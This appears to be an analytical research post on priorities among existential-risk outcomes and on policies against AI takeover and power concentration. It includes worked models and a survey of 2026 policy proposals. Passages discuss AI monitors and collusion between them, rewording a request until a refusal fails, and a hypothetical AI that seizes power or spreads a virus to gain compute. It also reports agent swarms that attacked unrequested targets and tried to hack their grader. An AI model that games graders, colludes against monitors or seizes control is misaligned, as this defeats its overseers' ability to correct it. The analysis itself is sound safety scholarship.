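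This reply removes much of the practical disagreement, because both sides would try to prevent a permanent dictatorship or the permanent mistreatment of digital minds. But it doesn't cover small changes in who gets which galaxies, and it stretches the word "catastrophe". If MacAskill is right that the average future in which humanity survives achieves only 5–10% of what it could, many peaceful and prosperous futures would count as existential catastrophes. Following Maxipok would then include much of the work that he recommends as an alternative to it.

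Dividing resources among a huge number of groups could also make all surviving futures about equally valuable. Suppose each group has an equal share of resources and a 10% chance of using it well. With ten groups, there is about a 35% chance that none does and a 26% chance that at least two do, so the result could vary a lot. With a million groups, the share of resources used well would almost certainly be between 9.9% and 10.1%. Every future in which humanity survived would then be worth about the same, so only survival would matter.

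This reply fails because it assumes that the groups' values are independent. All the groups would descend from one civilisation, and they might all take advice from similar AI systems. If something we did today raised every group's chance of using its share well from 10% to 12%, the future would be a fifth better. Dichotomy requires that no action could do this, and the existence of many groups is no reason to think that none could.

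Governments can also agree on avoiding catastrophe more easily than on any positive aim. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should last forever. This is a good reason to put avoiding catastrophe first in diplomacy. But it applies better to extinction than to existential catastrophe, because a government that hopes to spread its own authoritarian system across the world will not agree that its success would be a catastrophe.

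A shared aim also doesn't produce agreement on how to achieve it. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the argument, objected that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. People who want to make AI safer disagree about whether to slow its development or to continue and hope to solve alignment before someone worse builds a dangerous system. And some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals don't require governments to agree on values. For instance, countries could temporarily ban space settlement because they can't yet agree on who should get what.

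## How counting only two outcomes changes priorities

People who reject Dichotomy can still rank projects as if it were true, by asking only how much each project lowers the chance of catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi's distinction between existential and trajectory impact lets us calculate what such a ranking leaves out.

As before, P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, and the subscripts x and b stand for taking the action and for wasting the same time or money. The existential impact, which comes from the change in P, and the trajectory impact, which comes from the change in K, add up to the action's total impact:

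(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

Anyone who counts only catastrophes misses the trajectory impact, whether it is good or bad.

### A safer but worse future

In Strong World Government, a case from *Beyond Existential Risk*, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1% chance that this happens during the century. A strong world government would lower that chance to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

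Suppose the probability of survival is 0.99 without a world government (P_b) and 1 with one (Pₓ), and the future, if humanity survives, is worth 1 without a world government (K_b) and 0.95 with one (Kₓ). The existential impact is 0.01 × 1, or +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05, so the world government lowers expected value by 0.04. Under Maxipok, it is still the better choice, because a 5% loss of the future's value is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

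Whether the world government is worth having depends on how large the risk is and how long it lasts. It would be worth having if the chance of extinction were above 5%. It would also be worth having if the 1% risk came back every century and the government removed it each time. Without the government, humanity would have about a 6% chance of going extinct within six centuries, which is already more than 5%.

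### Five outcomes and three projects

Most projects would change the probabilities of more than two outcomes. The probabilities and values in the following example are invented, and "prosperous shortfall" means a future in which people thrive but miss most of what was possible.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| AI takeover with survivors | 15% | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
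| Permanent autocracy | 15% | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Prosperous shortfall | 45% | 0.3 | 0.135 |
| Near-best future | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |

The expected value of the future is the sum of the last column, 0.2575. A foundation can pay for one of three projects:

- **Pandemic defence** lowers the chance of extinction from 15% to 14%. The other four outcomes become more likely in proportion to their probabilities. Their average value is about 0.30, so the project adds 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.0030.
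- **Coup prevention** lowers the chance of autocracy from 15% to 13% and raises the chance of a prosperous shortfall from 45% to 47%. It adds 0.02 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.0040.
- **A campaign for digital minds** leaves every probability as it was, but leads people in prosperous futures to treat digital minds better. This raises the value of a prosperous shortfall from 0.30 to 0.32 and adds 0.45 × 0.02, or 0.0090.

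If the foundation counts only extinction, it will pay for pandemic defence, because the other two projects don't make extinction less likely. If it counts takeover and autocracy as catastrophes too, it will pay for coup prevention, which lowers the total chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. Pandemic defence lowers that total by only about 0.65 points, since some of the worlds it saves go on to suffer a takeover or an autocracy. The campaign for digital minds lowers neither the chance of extinction nor the total chance of catastrophe, although it does three times as much good as pandemic defence.

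The broader count also exaggerates the value of coup prevention, making it look about 3.1 times as good as pandemic defence when the true ratio is 1.3. This happens because it counts autocracy as worthless and a prosperous shortfall as equal to a near-best future. In the example, autocracy is already worth something, so each point that coup prevention moves is worth less than each point that pandemic defence moves.

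### When the ranking changes

The ranking depends on values that people disagree about and on how much the campaign can achieve. The table shows the gain from each project under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Pandemic defence | Coup prevention | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.0030 | 0.0040 | **0.0090** |
| Autocracy is worth 0.2 | 0.0032 | 0.0020 | **0.0090** |
| Autocracy is worth −0.3 | 0.0023 | **0.0120** | 0.0090 |
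| The campaign raises a prosperous shortfall only to 0.306 | 0.0030 | **0.0040** | 0.0027 |
| Takeover with survivors is worth 0.7, autocracy 0.6 and a prosperous shortfall 0.85 | **0.0080** | 0.0050 | 0.0019 |

Pandemic defence ranks above coup prevention if autocracy is worth more than about 0.145. Coup prevention ranks first of the three if autocracy is worth less than −0.15, which is possible if the ruler is likely to be cruel.

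The last row could describe someone who cares mainly about whether people are alive and living well. For this person, extinction is far worse than anything else in the table, so they can pick the right project by counting only extinction. (The row assumes the campaign closes the same share of the gap between a prosperous shortfall and a near-best future as before.) A simple count can be a good guide for people with certain values, but anyone who uses it is in effect adopting those values.

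Counting takeover and autocracy as catastrophes would have another drawback for this person. Suppose a project made AI systems less likely to kill people if they seized power, and so moved one percentage point of probability from extinction to takeover with survivors. That change would be worth 0.0070 with the values in the last row and 0.0005 with the original ones. The broader count would value it at zero in both cases, because it treats both outcomes as catastrophes.

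### The S and F model

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses a simpler model to compare whole problems. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we avoid one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is approximately S × F.

In MacAskill's illustration, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future has an expected value of 8%. Raising S to 100% would increase this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising F to 100% while S stayed the same would increase it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

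In general, the ratio between the two gains is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

The ratio is only 1.9 when S is 65% and F is 50%, but it is 9,801 when S is 99% and F is 1%. It is 1 when S and F are equal, and survival becomes the bigger problem when S is lower than F. For someone who puts S at 40% and F at 60%, for example, the ratio is 0.44. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a summary of the series, MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for people with a very high p(doom).

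The ratio also depends on what counts as near-worthless. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which sets out the model in full, draws the line at 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future. By that standard, a takeover with survivors, valued at 0.05, counts as survival. In the five-outcome example, this makes S 85%, F about 30%, and the ratio 13. If we instead count takeover and autocracy as failures to survive, and treat them as worthless, S is 55%, F is about 43%, and the ratio falls to 1.6.

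Forethought acknowledges that its dividing line between S and F can put one AI takeover under S and another under F, and says it couldn't find a better one. That makes the ratio a poor basis for choosing between projects that deal with takeovers or coups. It is safer to list the outcomes and calculate the gain directly.

### Whole problems and the next dollar

Nobody can close either gap, so a donor needs to know how much good the next donation would do. *Discussion Thread*, a 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about extinction and the value of the future, asked participants to think the same way about the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two.

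Suppose the next $10 million could raise S from 80% to 80.1%, which would add 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001, to S × F. To do as much good by raising F, the same money would have to move it from 10% to 10.0125%. That would close 1/7,200 of the gap between F and 100%, while the increase in S would close 1/200 of the gap between S and 100%. The share to be closed is 36 times smaller for F, but that doesn't show that $10 million could close it.

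A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked whether people should radically cut spending on biological and nuclear risks. The sizes of the two gaps aren't enough to answer this. If a few cheap measures would remove much of the remaining pandemic risk, they could be the best use of the next dollar even though the gap in F is far larger.

Work on one factor also makes work on the other more valuable, because the model multiplies them. If F doubled from 10% to 20%, each percentage point of S would be worth twice as much. Some projects raise both. Suppose better alignment raised S from 80% to 81% and F from 10% to 10.5%. The future's expected value would rise by about 0.005, but only 0.001 of this is existential impact, so someone who counted only catastrophes would count about a fifth of the benefit.

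### Can anyone raise F?

Forethought compares the two problems by scale (how much value is at stake), neglectedness (how little work others are doing) and tractability (how much progress extra work would make). It guesses that F is 10 to 100 times as neglected as S but only a hundredth to a tenth as tractable, so the two roughly cancel out. If F has 36 times the scale of S, these guesses imply that extra work on F does 3.6 to 360 times as much good as extra work on S. If F has only 1.9 times the scale, the range is 0.19 to 19, so work on S could be better.

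The case for neglectedness starts from the fact that most people don't want to die. The US government values a life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Hardly anyone would pay much to make sure that people use distant galaxies well. But people's desire not to die could also make S more tractable, because it may be easier to convince them that something they already fear is likely than to make them care about something new.

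A single company or country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research without anyone else's permission. Rights for AI systems and rules for dividing up space require laws and often treaties, which people who profit from AI labour may oppose. The field of AI safety also took years to build, and new fields might not produce anything useful before superintelligence arrives. Forethought thinks the most neglected work on F looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

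But work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, when there were hardly any organisations to join or fund. Forethought also argues that problems rarely differ enormously in tractability. Suppose that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it. Solving 10% of a problem ten times less tractable would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved after one doubling, and large, neglected problems that easy must be rare. This is a reason not to assume that F is thousands of times harder to improve than S, but a hundredfold difference could still decide which to prioritise.

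David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, makes a more basic objection. We have a fairly good idea of what could cause extinction and how to avoid causing it, but the possible futures after survival are open-ended. Manheim thinks most attempts to improve them would help in some plausible futures and do harm in others.

A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* points out that digital minds with rights could soon outnumber humans and leave them without power, so the campaign for digital minds might do harm. Suppose it has a 55% chance of raising the value of a prosperous shortfall from 0.30 to 0.32 and a 45% chance of lowering it to 0.28. Its expected gain then falls from 0.0090 to 0.0009, well below that of pandemic defence. The campaign would need about a 67% chance of helping to beat pandemic defence, and about 72% to beat coup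 prevention.

Two commenters replied to Manheim that advanced AI could make lasting influence possible, because AI systems or institutions with stable goals could pursue them for a very long time. Manheim answered that getting those goals right is the task of AI alignment, which most people already consider work on existential risk. This overlap weakens the case for treating F as a separate cause, but alignment work's effects on F are still just as valuable. A developer who chooses between two equally safe sets of goals for an AI system still affects how good the future will be.

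Work on survival can also do harm. If the future contains more suffering than happiness, K_b is negative, and making survival more likely lowers expected value. The S and F model avoids this problem by assuming that F is positive.

### Which worlds get saved

An average value for F may also be the wrong number to use for work on survival. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, points out that the future could be very good on average but much less good in the worlds where we prevent a particular catastrophe. For example, people may become ever more peaceful, or they may always be prone to war. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either world, so deflecting one saves an average future. Preventing nuclear war mostly saves violent worlds, because peaceful ones are unlikely to have one.

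In a numerical example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. If we then learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our help, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world. The expected value of F is now 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, so saving the world is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average suggested.

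This would also change the five-outcome example, where pandemic defence adds 0.0030 because the worlds it saves are average ones. If 40% of the saved worlds instead went on to a takeover with survivors, 40% to autocracy and 20% to a prosperous shortfall, their average value would be 0.12, and pandemic defence would add only 0.0012.

It is hard to know how large this effect is. Commenters on *Which World Gets Saved* note that many catastrophes would be accidents, which are weaker evidence of how violent people are, and that a war may be better evidence about a particular crisis than about human nature over millions of years. The effect could also go the other way. If advanced AI needs very little computing power, a takeover is more likely, but each computer could also support more good lives, so the worlds we save from AI takeover might be better than average. Forethought thinks the pessimistic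 argument is stronger but calls this debatable.

Trammell's point is a reason to favor projects that make the world safer by making it wiser or more cooperative. If such a project prevents a war, it has probably also improved the future that follows, whereas a bunker can save people without changing how they treat one another.

### If the danger never ends

Surviving this century matters less if humanity is likely to die out in the next. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calculates how much less. Suppose every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r, and that an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk. It saves humanity with probability f × r. A saved humanity can expect v/r of value, counting this century. The action is therefore worth

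f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk makes the action more likely to save humanity, but it also means humanity won't last as long afterward, and the two effects cancel out.

The result changes if risk is high now but soon falls, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries. If the 20% risk lasts twenty centuries instead, the same action is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity will probably die out before the risk falls.

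Continuing risk is therefore a strong objection to the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than helping people today. It has less effect on the choice between S and F, because a permanent improvement also loses its value when civilisation ends. Suppose one project cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, while another makes every century 5% better, starting with this one. If the risk stays at 20% for ever, the projects are worth 0.1 and 0.2 centuries. If it falls to 0.1% after this century, they are worth about 20 and 40, so improving the future is still twice as good.

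The comparison does change if the worlds that survival work saves face a higher risk than usual. Those worlds would have shorter futures, which is another reason to value saving them less. If people can lower the risk in later centuries, for example by building better institutions, that could be worth more than either project. The S and F model leaves this out because, in the model, nobody today can affect survival after this century.

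Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, richer societies or space settlement will make extinction unlikely soon enough, but sets aside the possibility that AI could do so by putting one power in charge of the world. If that power were a permanent dictatorship, humanity might be safe from extinction but still lose most of the value of its future, and someone who counted only extinctions would consider this a success.

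## Which interventions help across the range

A measure that lowers the risk of extinction can raise the risk of permanent dictatorship, so anyone comparing measures should check each one against every intermediate outcome. In the table below, "Help" means the measure probably makes an outcome less likely or less bad, and "Harm" means the opposite. "Doubt" means there are good arguments on both sides or the effect is probably small.

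| Measure | Gradual disempowerment | Power concentration | AI takeover | Lost ability to correct errors | Recoverable catastrophe | Prosperous shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Doubt | Doubt | Help | Doubt | Help | Doubt |
| Slower development | Help | Doubt | Help | Doubt | Help | Doubt |
| Limits on access to strong models | Doubt | **Harm** | Doubt | Doubt | Help | **Harm** |
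| Wide access to strong models | Doubt | Help | Doubt | Doubt | **Harm** | Help |
| Checks on AI-enabled coups | Doubt | Help | Help | Doubt | Doubt | Help |
| AI tools for deliberation and oversight | Doubt | Help | Doubt | Help | Help | Help |
| Resilience to disasters | Doubt | Help | Doubt | Doubt | Help | Help |
| Commitments that expire unless renewed | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Help | Doubt | Help |

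These entries are judgements, and readers could reasonably disagree with several. Most of the measures appear in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, where MacAskill says he expects many of his suggestions to turn out to be misguided or even harmful. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls the core of his argument surprisingly robust but criticises excessive speculation.

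Only one of the eight measures is rated "Help" for gradual disempowerment, because none of them gives institutions a lasting reason to need people. Slower development only postpones the day when AI can do nearly all work. People could use that time, while they still have bargaining power, to secure something like a stake in the market for every citizen.

### Why aligned AI is not enough

If every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, AI systems would not take over on their own initiative and would cause fewer accidents. But a general could order robots to surround parliament, and companies would still replace their accountants with cheaper software. An AI would confirm a frightened user's suspicions if she wanted it to, and someone who owned a galaxy could fill it with monuments to himself.

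MacAskill distinguishes several aims of alignment research, and how far the research helps with these problems depends on which aim it pursues. Corrigibility means that AI lets people correct it or stop it. Control means that AI can't do serious harm even if it tries, for example because other AI systems check its actions and report anything suspicious. Both protect against AI takeover but wouldn't hinder the general. Value-alignment means that AI wants to do good, so it might object to his orders.

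MacAskill thinks value-alignment deserves more weight than someone concerned only with survival would give it. An AI adviser with good values could push back when a president proposed something selfish. And if AI took over anyway, its values would determine what followed. An AI that cared somewhat about people might take power without violence, leave them a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth, and keep only the resources outside the solar system. It could use those resources for a thriving AI civilisation, for paperclips, or for torturing simulations of its enemies.

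Giving an AI better values could make a takeover less bad, but an AI with firm values also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change them. Suppose the future is worth 50 if people stay in control and 5 if AI takes over, and the chance of a takeover is 10%. The expected value is then 45.5. If better values made a takeover worth 40 but doubled its chance to 20%, the expected value would rise to 48. If they raised the chance to 50%, it would fall to 45.

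MacAskill would prefer to give AI a good method for revising its moral views, because an AI can use even a slightly flawed method to correct the method itself, but would tend to preserve slightly flawed values. He doubts that companies will do this, since they want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak writes that AI should "serve humanity, not lead it", and worries about plans that give more control to a "good" AI. MacAskill, by contrast, fears that people will give helpful and moral AI too little influence over the most important decisions. Both could accept an arrangement in which AI advises and people decide, but this is hard to maintain because busy people tend to approve whatever the system recommends.

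### Should AI refuse to help with a power grab?

A person plotting to seize power needs many accomplices, any of whom may refuse, and some developers want their AI to refuse too. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses in training its Claude models. In the part on dangerous concentrations of power, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately.

Barak calls this part thoughtful and shares its aim, but he thinks that relying on a model's character to prevent a power grab is "doomed to fail". He doubts that AI on a classified network would recognise a purge, and he considers it undemocratic for companies to build AI that could decide to defy a government by leaking its secrets. He believes that Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance were good for civil liberties, but he would not want an AI to act as Snowden did.

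This objection is much stronger against leaking than against refusing. An AI that declines to audit 50,000 opposition donors leaves people free to do the audits themselves or argue about them in court. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's summary, also says that when aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight.

Refusal alone is a weak safeguard, though, because a president can keep trying. If the AI has an independent 90% chance of refusing each new wording of the request, a president who tries ten wordings has about a 65% chance of succeeding. A human official who refused might warn her colleagues, but a fresh copy of the AI has no record of the earlier attempts.

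Trying to misuse an AI becomes risky only if somebody else finds out. Barak makes this point about a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to misuse an American model. If the worst outcome is a refusal, the officer may as well try, but the risk of detection could deter him. The same reasoning applies to a president, provided that the AI's records reach a court or legislative committee he doesn't control.

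Barak therefore puts more trust in oversight than in character, and wants AI to do much of the overseeing. Officials can't hide wrongdoing from an AI monitor by burying it in documents. People can also erase the monitor's memory after an inspection, so they can show it more secrets than they would show a human inspector. But legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adopt AI. If that continues, a president could have far better AI than the people who are supposed to oversee him.

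AI monitors are useful only if they don't collude with the systems they watch. If three monitors each miss 20% of violations independently, fewer than 1% of violations will get past all three. If they collude, they could let every violation through. Barak argues that collusion is unlikely because today's models fail by doing their task the wrong way, not by covertly pursuing their own goals.

The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to doubt this. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The agents may have been pursuing a good score rather than a secret long-term goal, but they could clearly work together in ways their operators did not want.

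Since each safeguard can fail, a country needs several. MacAskill suggests thorough testing, security measures that limit what even a company's senior executives can do with its models, and military AI from more than one supplier. He also wants several branches of government to share oversight. Checks on coups are marked "Help" under AI takeover partly because a test for hidden loyalty to a company's founder might also reveal an AI system's own hidden goals.

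### Control against distribution

Humanity can lose its ability to steer the future in two opposite ways. One person, group or AI system can capture that ability, or competition can erode it until nobody has it. Measures against one danger often make another worse, most clearly in the case of access to strong AI models.

Barak describes a choice between control and distribution. Control means restricting the best models to governments or trusted parties, keeping AI research secret and limiting open models. Distribution means letting many people use strong AI and making its use inside governments and AI companies more transparent. He thinks neither extreme is likely to end well.

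Suppose a new model can help design a dangerous virus, and the government allows only twenty approved organisations to use it. This keeps the model from terrorists, but also from newspapers, opposition parties and most other countries. If everyone can use the model, a journalist could use it to check a million tax audits for political bias, but a terrorist could use it to help design a virus.

Wide access could also speed up gradual disempowerment, because thousands of competing companies can't easily agree to keep people in charge. But it also gives workers and voters capable advisers of their own. Limits on access might slow the replacement of people but leave them with worse tools for defending their interests. Both measures therefore have a "Doubt" in that column.

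How far to limit access to advanced AI depends on how bad one considers each possible loss. Suppose limits lower the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by four percentage points, but raise the chance of permanent autocracy by one. The limits are worth having only if autocracy is less than four times as bad as the disaster. Someone who puts living people first might well accept them, but someone who cares mostly about the far future probably wouldn't, because humanity can recover from the disaster but not from the autocracy.

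Governments can avoid part of this conflict by restricting only the most dangerous abilities. Barak thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. AI can make software cheaper to fix, and even a small charity could have AI agents install updates and watch its network around the clock. Spreading access to AI is at least as important in cybersecurity as blocking attackers.

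It is less clear whether AI will favour defence against biological weapons. An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as information, but information may be the main obstacle. Barak supports refusing dangerous questions about biology to buy time, because open models will eventually be able to answer them. A company could release a model that writes software and checks tax records while blocking its help with biological viruses.

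Companies also need to detect people who get around such blocks, which conflicts with privacy. Barak suggests having AI monitors read users' conversations, with no human access and strict limits on what the monitors may report and how long the data is kept. This is better than having employees read everything, but a future government could change the rules and use the same monitors for surveillance, so the rules would need protection against such changes.

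A company might conclude that its best model is too dangerous for the public and use it only internally. Barak objects that training the next model and working on national security are the riskiest uses. He argues that if a model is reliable enough for those, the company should also be able to make a public version safe. That doesn't quite follow, because a billion users include many more attackers than a company's staff. But he is right that failures in internal use are easier to miss, which is why limits on access are marked only "Doubt" under AI takeover.

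MacAskill mentions a surprising argument for concentrating decisions. If the value of the future is the product of many factors, one person who gets all the major decisions right could produce a better future than many people who each get some right. The expected value could be higher even if that person were slightly worse at each decision. But he warns against acting on this. People who seek power for themselves may behave less nobly than they expect or misjudge who is responsible enough to have it, and others will oppose them.

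He also thinks that considering outcomes other than AI takeover makes plans for a single project to build superintelligence look worse, unless the project divides power well. One option is a coalition of democracies in which no member can act alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already supply important parts of the chip industry, so the United States would need their cooperation early on. Terrorists would still find it hard to get the strongest models, and no single president could decide how to use them.

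### Tools, defences and expiry dates

AI tools for deliberation include fact-checkers, forecasting systems and programs that help countries negotiate. MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on such tools than too much. Governments may fall behind because of privacy concerns and purchasing rules, or because officials never find time to learn what AI can do. He suggests an independent agency that rates AI models on how well they help people form accurate beliefs.

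The evidence on knowledge collapse and careless checking suggests that relying too much on AI is also a serious danger, though the design of AI tools can reduce it. Judging by the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a tool that shows a minister the evidence should improve her judgement more than one that only tells her what to conclude.

Resilience has fewer opponents. Barak recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting new viruses early, and preparing vaccines and protective equipment. Most of these measures would also help in a natural pandemic. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) has two parts, one on resilience to biological and cyber attacks and the other on obligations for AI developers.

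Resilience gets a "Help" under power concentration and prosperous shortfall because MacAskill, like Rozendal, fears that disasters would damage politics. It gets only a "Doubt" under AI takeover. In a story by Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI releases a virus so that desperate people will give it computing power to find a cure. Good defences against viruses would block that plan, but a superintelligence could probably find another.

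Commitments that expire unless renewed help keep today's mistakes from becoming permanent. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements began five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that.

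MacAskill thinks expiry dates especially suit decisions nobody yet knows how to make well, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space. Since AI could bring a lot of change in a short time, a law could expire after a set amount of computation rather than a set number of years.

He suggests expiry dates for all major new laws and institutions, which goes too far. A law against giving one person sole command of an army's robots should not lapse after twenty years, because a plotter could wait for it to expire or block its renewal. Expiry dates suit laws that grant power or divide resources much better than laws that restrain the powerful. They also assume that people can still judge whether a law has worked. A deadline does little good if a parliament asks its AI adviser whether to renew the adviser's own powers.

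### What slowing down could achieve

In September 2026, Amodei argued that calls to slow AI made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He called today's models a "gold mine" of such insight and wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Barak agrees that time for safety research is the most convincing reason for a pause. He is less sure that society would use the time to adapt, because governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change. A pause on new models could also intensify competition if companies rushed to win customers for their existing ones. People might then lose jobs and influence to current AI just as quickly as they would without a pause.

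Countries face a similar problem, since China could take the lead if the United States slows down. MacAskill is somewhat hopeful because hardly any leader wants an economy that doubles every six months, as they could lose power. Each country would also probably notice if the other broke an agreement, so both have a reason to keep cooperating. He adds that a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

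Enforcing a pause could itself concentrate power. Inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, and companies might disguise training as ordinary use of existing models. Barak warns that very intrusive inspections could give too much power to whoever ran them, and that a pause might entrench today's leading companies. He still wants research on verification, so that a pause is an option if people need one.

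### Current proposals

Most current proposals concern the companies that build the strongest models. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, asks the US government for a way to slow AI if necessary. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed it. Preparing for a slowdown does not commit anyone to one, so the request makes sense even for people who think a slowdown is probably unnecessary.

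Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and outlines a law, although he calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess a model whenever they begin training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
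- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed testers can block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside the companies with access like that of employees, as some supervisors do in banks.
- **A speed limit.** A company has to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing.** Companies can't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

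The rules on internal use could do the most to prevent a coup. A small group inside a company could gain a decisive advantage from a model that the company never releases, and a law that applied only at release would not cover that model. Evaluators embedded in the company would make such a model harder to keep secret.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic is starting with 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Losing all of that help for 14 days would set Anthropic back about seven days. The actual delay will be smaller because older models can keep helping. Even a 90-day wait would set Anthropic back at most about 45 days per model.

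Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can slow down voluntarily, but competition limits how long it can do so. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause makes misuse less likely, but if Anthropic's staff use a new model in the meantime, they gain an advantage over everyone else.

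*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) adds that the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that leading companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Small companies would be exempt, which partly answers his objection, but a newcomer approaching the frontier would need approval under rules that its established rivals had helped to write.

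A greater danger is that someone would abuse the power to block training. A president who controlled the testing agency could stop one company's models and approve those of a company that supplied his army. Judges should therefore be able to review the agency's decisions, and the agency should have to report to the legislature. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so state officials could act if Washington did not.

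The White House accord of September 2026 is less demanding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

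These deadlines are useful because anyone can see whether the companies meet them. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some influence over what the auditor finds. The accord also constrains only companies, so a president who wanted loyal AI for the army would face no new obstacle. Nor would an auditor check whether voters still had any influence.

Mandatory audits can be weak too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The evaluators could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if they missed a deadline. If five companies each released three models a year and the centre could finish only six evaluations, nine models would reach the public without a completed evaluation.

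### Which measures depend on one scenario

Whether limits on access do more good than harm depends on which danger is greater. Suppose they cut the chance of a disaster by a fifth and raise the chance of permanent autocracy by a fifth. If the chance of disaster were 30% and the chance of autocracy 10%, the limits would lower the first by six percentage points and raise the second by two. If the chances were reversed, the limits would lower the chance of disaster by two points and raise the chance of autocracy by six. Better defences against viruses that cut the chance of disaster by a fifth would help in both cases, by six points in the first and two in the second.

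Resilience is therefore one of the safest choices for someone unsure which outcome is most likely. Independent oversight and checks on AI-enabled coups are also good choices, because they protect against rulers, company heads and, to some extent, AI systems with hidden goals. They address the concern of those at the Summit on Existential Security who wanted more work on human takeover, but they are worth having even for someone who considers misaligned AI the greater danger. Expiry dates on grants of power and of space resources do little harm if today's decisions turn out to be right, and could prevent a great deal if they are wrong.

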